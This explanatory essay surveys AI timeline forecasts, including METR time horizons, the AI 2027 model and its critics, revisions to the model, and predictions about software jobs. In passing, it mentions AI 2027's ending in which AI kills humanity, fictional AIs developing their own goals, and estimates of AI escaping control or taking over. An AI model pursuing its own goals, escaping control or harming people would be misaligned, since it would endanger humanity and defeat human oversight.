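These dates are for a 50% success rate on METR's kind of task. They also depend on comparing results from different tests. METR (2026) changed its tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of 33 models. The new figures were mostly within the old margins of error. But the tasks were still too short for the newest models, and in May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The harder tasks it introduced in November dealt with that problem, but if they suit AI better than the old ones, some of the apparent progress came from changing the test.

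ErnestScribbler, a LessWrong user, reanalysed METR's data to see how much the results depend on the human timings. METR treats those timings as exact, although some come from very few attempts and others from tasks no human completed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, since a consistent error in the human timings could make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

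An error of that size amounts to 1.2 doublings, which would move the dates in the table by only about four months at the current pace. An error in the doubling time would matter far more, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR used stronger professionals to time the harder tasks. That would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and it would mean AI has been improving even faster than METR estimates.

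Nobody can directly check the right-hand column yet, because timing one person on a one-year task takes a year, and METR's method needs many such tasks.

### The cost of reinforcement learning

Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning uses computing power extremely inefficiently. During pretraining, a model gets feedback on every word it predicts. During reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of words of reasoning, or far more, and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that matching the improvement from 100 times as much thinking time takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

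Early gains were cheap because companies had spent so little on this training. Increasing it tenfold raises a model's total training cost by only 9% if it starts at 1% of that cost, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts at half. Ord's argument implies that the fast progress since 2024 was partly a one-off.

People who expect AGI soon can reply that a model can learn things from verified solutions to hard problems that it could not learn by predicting ordinary text. Methods may also improve. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched many of o1's results with a very simple version of the technique, which suggested that developers had plenty left to try.

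Early in 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, made a prediction much like Ord's, that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. Time horizons were then growing about tenfold a year. They were still growing at about that rate in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, but the prediction has another year to run. The continued growth doesn't refute Ord's point about cost either, because a time horizon doesn't include what the company paid to achieve it, and companies could have kept up the pace by spending much more.

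### What the market will pay

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the AI researcher Ege Erdil made an economic case that automating all remote work would probably take decades. AI that could do all that work would be worth roughly what employers pay people for it, which is many trillions of dollars a year, and buyers would bid for chips accordingly. Revenue at Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, is therefore a rough guide to how close such AI is.

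Nvidia's revenue grew from $4.7 billion in its 2015 financial year to $130 billion in its 2025 one, or about 40% a year. If remote workers earn $10 trillion a year worldwide, Nvidia's revenue would take another 13 years to reach that figure at the same growth rate. It would take longer if growth slows as chips take up more of the world's investment. But between 2023 and 2025 Nvidia's revenue more than doubled each year, and at that pace it would take under six years. This extrapolation gives a timeline of decades only if the recent boom is temporary.

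Todd thought revenue would lag well behind capability, because companies take time to adopt AI. An AI company might also use its best systems for its own research first, so AI could become very capable before it brought in much revenue.

In 2025 OpenAI expected revenue of $100–120 billion in 2029, and Anthropic expected $34.5 billion in 2027. By July 2026, by Todd's count, their combined revenue had already reached a rate of $100 billion a year. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach $10 trillion in late 2030, and if it doubled every year, in early 2033. Recent revenue therefore no longer suggests that reaching $10 trillion will take decades, unless growth slows sharply. Growth might slow that much, since $10 trillion is about a third of the US economy's annual output, and no industry has ever grown that large that fast.

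### Whether today's methods are enough

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academic researchers. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sceptics often cite this as expert opinion against short timelines.

But the question was about how AGI might be reached, so a researcher could expect it in 2031 and still agree with the majority if they thought it would take a new idea that somebody was likely to find by then. It's also unclear what counts as scaling a current approach. Training models to reason by reinforcement learning was a new idea in 2024 and standard practice a year later. Todd expected at least one more equally important discovery within four years.

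Experts have also misjudged what existing methods could do. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains that when you push a table, an object on it moves too, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. GPT-4 answered the question correctly within a year. LeCun's defenders replied that one right answer isn't understanding. One of them had seen a 2025 model attribute an economic downturn to a natural disaster that happened a month after the downturn began.

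The optimists' best evidence since then has come from mathematics. In March 2025 researchers gave several leading models that year's US Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students, and none scored above 5%. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

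In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong user djbinder (December 2026) found no support for the idea that AI succeeds mostly by searching for counterexamples, which takes persistence more than insight. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on 300 prominent problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

So language models do more than repeat what they have read. But a mathematical proof is unusually easy to check, and a model can practise on endless problems with known answers. Few jobs offer either advantage, so the 76% could still be right that AGI needs something more.

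### Test scores and real work

James Fodor and Yarrow Bouchard have argued that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, do not measure the ability to do real work. Fodor wrote in 2025 that developers optimize their models for the tests, and that the questions or close variants of them can end up in the training data. He also argued that small changes to a question can make a model fail, and that test designers choose problems that are easy to mark, which leaves out much of what people do at work.

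AI has proved results that nobody had proved before, so training on the solutions can't explain those successes. But the proofs aren't evidence that high test scores carry over to an ordinary office, where instructions are vague and workers have to get the necessary facts from other people.

METR agrees with much of this criticism. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share METR's graph often suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge workforce. METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do an employee's daily work. Its human testers, like new hires, don't know the project, so an experienced employee would finish many of the tasks sooner. The tasks are tidier than most real work, and AI does worse on messy ones. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole, not just whether it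 passes automatic checks.

Horizons also vary greatly by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth in several fields, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If both horizons double at the current pace, a hundredfold gap amounts to a delay of about two years, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean AGI is far off.

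In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam argues that the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and in real work is growing. He compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about how AI performs on their own employees' tasks with time horizons extrapolated from METR's data. The extrapolation used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, it gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one did.

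Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. In November, METR directly measured up to 27 hours at *50%* success, and 80% horizons are usually several times shorter. So 26.7 hours at 80% is probably well above what METR would have measured. Employees may also give AI tasks that nobody could complete, an objection that Naam discusses. Four months is also a short time to establish a trend.

Even so, correcting 26.7 hours to five would leave OpenAI's horizon 25 times shorter than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report that Naam drew on, also found its models weaker on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Fodor and Bouchard were right that tests overstate how much real work AI can do. Their objection would count heavily against AGI within a few years if ability at real work also keeps growing more slowly than test performance. Naam's data suggest this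 but don't yet prove it.

### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, three computer scientists who have long doubted predictions of imminent superintelligence, now focus on the gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They describe it as a "growing chasm" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

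In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and objected to treating it as a potential superintelligence. In November 2026, they and Bommasani called advanced AI transformative, expected its abilities to keep improving quickly, and took seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they expect people and organisations to determine how fast society changes. If AI designs drugs much faster, for example, patients will still have to wait for clinical trials unless regulators find a faster way to test drugs. On this view, AI could meet some definitions of AGI years before most people's work changed much.

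Other evidence supports their claim of a gap, but it is less clear that the gap is growing. Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on several measures after reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks from METR's November update that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But the staff rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. AI is getting better at open-ended work, but nobody has a reliable way to measure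 how fast.

Even before AI masters such work, it may bring AGI closer by speeding up the people who do it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the company's research priorities and judge the results. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

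The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz summarises METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. She also thought that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

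Outsiders can't check the assessment properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubling of research speed may not compound either, because AI could take over the parts of research that are easy to check and leave the rest to people, whose time would then limit further gains.

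If the doubling lasts, though, it weakens Todd's reason for expecting a slowdown around 2030. Suppose AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold. Effective computing power would then still grow twelvefold a year even if growth in computing power fell from fourfold a year to 1.33-fold. But researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, so a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too.

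## How did the AI 2027 authors turn those trends into a date?

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, extended METR's time-horizon trend into the future and judged how long a horizon AI would need to replace the best programmers. It then added time for abilities that METR's tests leave out. The forecasters' overall medians ranged from 2028 to 2033, although the scenario takes place in 2027. The group has since rebuilt its model. In 2025 it moved its forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 it moved them to earlier ones.

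### A story set in the most likely year

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in 2024. His 2021 forecast of the next five years of AI had correctly anticipated training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports, and the group set out to write a sequel.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. Its coding agents become good enough in early 2027 to speed up AI research, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows within months. In one ending AI kills humanity, and in the other a slowdown prevents this. The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. The team also ran about 25 role-playing exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

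Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the AI 2027 text to make it more engaging, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that was the most likely year, and because changing the date would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he saw about a one in five chance of AI moving at least that fast.

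Someone who saw only the scenario's website could easily have missed this. The title named one year, and the front page called the story a "best guess" and gave its goal as "predictive accuracy". Almost a million people visited in the first few weeks. The team did not explain on the front page until November 2025 that 2027 had been the most likely year and that the medians were later.

Giving each step in the story its most likely length also made the dates earlier. A step can take much longer than expected but can't take less than no time, so its most likely length is usually shorter than its median length. For example, one of the group's forecasters thought that making a superhuman programmer cheap and fast enough would take a median of six months, with an 80% chance of between one and 36 months. On the kind of curve he used, the most likely length is less than one month. A story that gives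 every step its most likely length will finish well before the median date, and possibly before the most likely date for the whole sequence.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team gave only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals its fictional AIs develop. Any specific guess about such goals is unlikely to be right. So events can differ from *AI 2027* in many details without showing that its pace was wrong.

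### The original model

In *Timelines Forecast*, the technical appendix on AI 2027's dates, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 copies of this AI programmer for each of its human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

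Their simpler method started from the longest tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 80% of the time, which were tasks that took people about 15 minutes. They estimated that this length, called the time horizon, was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 working years on the kind of tasks METR used, while Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

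They gave a 40–45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In that case *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

The table counts from March 2025 and uses only their central estimates.

| | Lifland's target (10 years) | Jurkovic's target (1.5 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 16.3 | 10 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | April 2031 | December 2028 |
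| Each doubling takes 10% less time | April 2028 | August 2027 |

Choosing a different curve moves Lifland's date by three years, and choosing a different target moves the constant-growth date by more than two. Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies may have better models than they release. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up its own development. They ran the calculation many times with inputs drawn from a range around each estimate, and both got a median of 2027.

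They preferred a second method, which started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. They then added time for each ability that those tasks don't require. Lifland allowed 18 months for handling longer tasks, six for working without ready-made tests, three for large bodies of code, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. With his other allowances, the total came to about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed about 75 months.

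| Median for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending time horizons | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| RE-Bench plus missing abilities | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After considering everything else | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

FutureSearch's forecasters said in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that they added the last year mainly because governments might intervene and companies might have setbacks or put other goals first. The appendix supported 2027 as a serious possibility, but nobody's overall median for a superhuman coder was that early.

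### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal examined the appendix and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The strongest objection was to the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 *nanoseconds*. With that change, the full simulation, which also included slower curves, still put the most likely date in 2026 and the median in 2035.

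titotal accepted that a curve can be a useful approximation even if it eventually breaks down, but saw no good evidence for this one. Lifland and Jurkovic had pointed out that METR's horizons had grown faster since 2024. They also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one day to two. titotal replied that the recent growth could be a one-time jump. Longer jobs might also be harder for AI to learn, since the internet has far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

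Another problem was that METR's graph had only 11 points, while the model had at least nine adjustable numbers. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched it about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each based on a plausible choice of which data to trust, and got superhuman coders in less than a year, in ten years, or never. The 10% reduction greatly affected the date, yet the original simulation treated it as exactly known.

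The model also fitted the past badly. Once titotal included the effect of AI speeding up research, the central curves missed much of METR's historical data. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up improvements in algorithms by 3–30%. The appendix showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves, which differed considerably from the curve's.

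Alexander and Kokotajlo shared a graph of *AI 2027*'s predicted time horizons and compared new AI models with it, but titotal found that the graph didn't come from the forecasting model.

### The reply, and a bug

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for the mistakes found, and agreed that the graph misrepresented the model. They also dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. But they maintained that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland estimated that someone who ruled out superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model should still put the chance of this at more than 10%.

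Their deeper disagreement with titotal was about whether to use judgment where data is missing. Lifland thought a forecaster should estimate every important factor, however roughly, because a model restricted to well-measured trends would leave some out. He called their model the "least bad" available and challenged others to improve on it. titotal thought that adding guesses made the forecast look more rigorous than it was, and objected to people basing life decisions on it.

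Others were divided too. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, welcomed the criticism but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response on the EA Forum, praised titotal's analysis but argued that imperfect models can still help people make decisions. Another Forum user answered that a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that Soviet output would overtake American output.

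titotal was right that the calculations gave little independent support for the dates, because the forecasters' own judgments largely determined the results. In December 2025 the group added a disclaimer saying that the forecast relied substantially on intuition. That doesn't show that the judgments were bad, and most of titotal's own six curves reached superhuman coders within ten years.

The same month, the group disclosed a bug in the code that estimated how much AI would speed up research. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders exist. Lifland and Jurkovic wanted the *extra* speed, 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end, to grow exponentially. Halfway there, progress should have been 1.87 times as fast. The code instead grew the whole multiplier exponentially and got 3.06, which made the model's median about nine months too early.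 The intended formula never falls below 1, so it would also have avoided the unrealistically slow past progress that titotal found by running the model backwards.

### How the dates moved

In December 2025 the group published a new model and replaced the superhuman coder with a slightly easier milestone, the *Automated Coder*. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition doesn't require the company to dismiss anyone, so meeting it wouldn't by itself end software engineering as a job. The milestone would also be hard to observe, because no company is likely to face that choice.

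| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Rapid AI-driven progress (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 model | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

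The first change delayed the median forecast by about two years, but early in 2026 several newspapers reported a much longer delay because they had compared the original most likely year, 2027, with medians from the new model. The AI Futures Project complained about this in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but conceded that it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently.

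The dates then moved earlier by about a year and a half. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), time horizons had kept growing fast in newly tested models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which would take roughly six months at his new doubling time.

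### Extrapolating coding uplift

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers produce software with AI than without it. They gave uplift the most weight.

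An uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so they tracked uplift minus one, which is the extra output that AI provides. If that quantity keeps doubling at a constant rate, the wait for an Automated Coder is

*d* × log₂((*A* − 1) / (*u* − 1)),

where *u* is today's uplift, *A* is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's central estimates were 2x, 20x and five months. The extra output therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings, which is 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028.

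The target matters much less than it did in the original model. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the uplift of an Automated Coder in their full model, adds less than four months. By contrast, Lifland's and Jurkovic's time horizon targets in 2025 were more than six doublings apart.

The other two inputs matter a great deal, and Kokotajlo had to choose them from conflicting evidence. A METR experiment found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x but probably underestimated the benefit, so he treated 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible value. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4x in an April 2026 survey. Changes in the company's surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after allowing for an unusually strong new model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because colleagues he respected thought growth was slower. The last column of the table doubles his figure to show the effect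 of slower growth.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | March 2029 | April 2030 | January 2034 |
| 1.2x | July 2028 | May 2029 | February 2032 |
| 2x | November 2027 | May 2028 | March 2030 |
| 4x | May 2027 | September 2027 | November 2028 |

The method can give dates almost seven years apart, depending on whose measurements one trusts and whether growth slows. Even if everyone agreed on 2x, a doubling time twice as long would delay the Automated Coder by 21 months.

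Kokotajlo's overall median was six months earlier than this calculation gives. His full forecast also used time horizons and revenue, allowed for AI speeding up research, and considered how closely events were matching *AI 2027*. He was struck that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing beliefs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached the same date.

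### The November revision

The forecast changed again less than three months later, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from that assessment that AI had sped up the company's progress 1.7-fold. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

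They now think a *Superhuman AI Researcher* will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is harder than automating coding, because research also requires judging which experiments are worth running. In August, Kokotajlo put this milestone at the end of 2028. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

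They again used several methods. They got mid-2028 by extrapolating researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and July or September 2027 by extrapolating AI's research judgment. They also took the August model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027. This last method is the most fragile, because if the August model was wrong in its structure, keeping the few simulations that happened to match won't correct it. The forecasters looked for why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

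Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) he argued that people were changing their forecasts too quickly. He said Anthropic might have given its researchers much more computing power for experiments. If that power had grown to twice its usual level, it could have made progress 1.24 times as fast without extra help from AI. He also doubted that AI able to do AI research would quickly master other professions, where it might have to collect new data first.

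In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the forecasters were right to move their dates earlier and that many people should have done so months before. But he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

### Honest updating or a method too loose to test?

The group's dates have moved both earlier and later, as one would expect from honest forecasters, because a forecaster who already knows which way the next revision will go should make it now. Someone who only wanted to raise the alarm would have had little reason to publish a delay of about two years, reward a critic, or disclose a bug that had made the dates too early. The group published its inputs and full probability ranges, so anyone can see what changed.

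A sceptic can object that the method has enough adjustable parts to justify almost any date. The AI Futures Project changed the model, the milestone and several inputs within 20 months, so it is hard to know which forecast to check against events. In the comments on the December 2025 model, one reader asked the group whether anything could prove it wrong before an Automated Coder appeared or 2031 ended, and requested smaller predictions from named people.

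Some of the ranges are also very wide. In August, Lifland gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. Almost nothing that happens in the 2030s could be strong evidence against that forecast. Kokotajlo's range, January 2027 to April 2030, is much easier to test, because he gave only a 10% chance that April 2030 would pass without an Automated Coder. But his forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and the group is now calling for a pause in frontier AI development. If a pause happens, it may never be possible to test his forecast fairly.

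Both readings are partly right. The forecasters' conduct looks honest, but their final dates still depend heavily on judgment. The August model did make at least one prediction that could be checked quickly, and if METR's estimate is right, the progress it predicted was too slow. Uplift offers another early test. With Kokotajlo's August inputs, it should reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June and 9x in November. Those numbers are far enough apart that even a rough experiment could show whether he is badly wrong, as long as it measures what programmers produce and not just how much faster they feel.

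## If AI writes most code, will software jobs disappear?

Software jobs could survive AI writing nearly all code if people still have to do other parts of the work and customers buy much more software when it gets cheaper. AI that can do every part of the job would probably eliminate them, though employers might take years to adopt it.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. This is the best-known forecast on the subject, though it was about code rather than jobs. It was wrong for code in general and came true at Anthropic about a year late.

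### Who forecast what

Amodei made the forecast in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all code. He said programmers would still have to decide what an application should do, make the main design choices, fit new code to other people's, and judge whether a design was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as it was bad at those things. But he expected it to take over these "little islands" eventually, in programming and in every other industry.

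*AI 2027*, published a month later, describes a scenario in which the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil by late 2026 because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. By mid-2027 in this scenario, companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers.

In late 2025, Amodei denied that his forecast implied job losses. He said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* that if Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes 90% of a company's code, the company usually needs "just as many software engineers" and possibly more.

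At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he made the stronger forecast that AI might be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work from start to finish. *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'* (Rahul M, 2026) included his hesitation in the quotation: "I think… I don't know…" *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) recast this as a belief that engineers "may soon be an extinct species".

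A few weeks later, in Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei complained that people kept misunderstanding him. He said AI writing 90% of code and companies needing 90% fewer engineers were "worlds apart". In between, AI would write all the code, then do 90% of engineers' other tasks, such as testing and writing memos, and then do all of today's tasks. Even then, engineers could move on to higher-level work. But he also thought demand for engineers would eventually fall by 90%, though he didn't say when.

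Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, thought the job title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of 2026, according to Munis (2026), in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*. But people can lose a title and keep the work, and in October Anthropic was still reporting how much code it produced per engineer.

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, has been more cautious about jobs. In mid-2026 he gave a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would exist by 2027. When a reader of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, offered to bet against a collapse in employment, someone who appears to be Alexander replied that he wasn't sure there would be one, because AI already wrote over 90% of code and the market for programmers had "barely changed".

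| Date | Speaker | Forecast | What it is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code in 3–6 months and "may" write essentially all in 12 | Code |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | Turmoil for junior engineers in late 2026, almost no hiring of programmers by mid-2027 | Hiring |
| Late 2025 | Amodei | Companies whose AI writes 90% of code need as many engineers, or more | Jobs |
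| January 2026 | Amodei | AI "might" do most or all of engineers' work in 6–12 months | Tasks |
| Early 2026 | Amodei | Demand for engineers falls by 90%, no date given | Jobs |
| February 2026 | Cherny | The title "software engineer" could be gone by the end of 2026 | Job title |
| Mid-2026 | Alexander | Employment might not collapse even if AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Jobs |

Alexander belongs to the effective altruism movement and has often defended it. Amodei has distanced himself from it, and Cherny's only obvious connection is his employer. So the boldest claims about software jobs came more from a company associated with the movement than from the movement's members.

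Within the movement, 80,000 Hours has long recommended software engineering as a way into AI safety research. In 2025 Todd advised readers to learn skills that AI would make more valuable, such as leading people and using AI. He thought the value of coding skills was harder to predict. He expected average wages to rise before they fell, because automating part of the work makes the remaining skills scarcer.

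In the early days of AI coding assistants, programmers on a forum that many effective altruists read were similarly calm. A user who expected AI to replace most software jobs asked what to tell computer science students. One engineer replied that many of the most senior people in the profession spend less than 20% of their time on code, and advised students to get good at working out what customers need. But the engineer thought this would protect only about the top fifth of people then entering the field. Others recommended learning several unrelated skills, so that automating one wouldn't end a career.

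### What happened to the 90% forecast

The three to six months in Amodei's forecast ended in September 2025. That month he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, and Amodei said he meant many teams, "not uniformly".

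Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, based partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, concluded that he was wrong. AI wrote around 90% of the code on a minority of teams. Across the company, it wrote about half of the lines that engineers merged into the shared code. The share was probably closer to 90% including throwaway scripts, but few people would have understood the forecast that way.

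Redwood works on the risk of AI escaping human control, and the writer put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 20%, so the criticism did not come from someone who thinks AI is overhyped. The writer read Amodei's words as roughly 65% confidence that AI would write 90% of the code within six months. It is not unusual for a forecast made with that much confidence to be wrong, and Redwood wanted AI companies to make more short-term forecasts. The writer was more worried that Amodei had called the forecast true without clearly correcting himself, when he had an incentive to make AI progress look fast.

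Claude's share of Anthropic's code kept rising. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the new production code that Anthropic merged, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026). Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026), which reports on the updated filing, puts Claude's share of code contributions in September at more than 90%.

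So Anthropic reached 90% by about twelve months after Amodei's latest date, if the company counted code roughly the same way throughout. These figures are hard to reconcile with what he told Patel early in 2026, that 90% had already "happened at Anthropic". But people who dismissed the forecast in 2025 were also wrong if they thought AI was nowhere near writing most of a leading company's code. Redwood's estimate that 90% would take 9 to 15 months from March 2025 was probably slightly too early.

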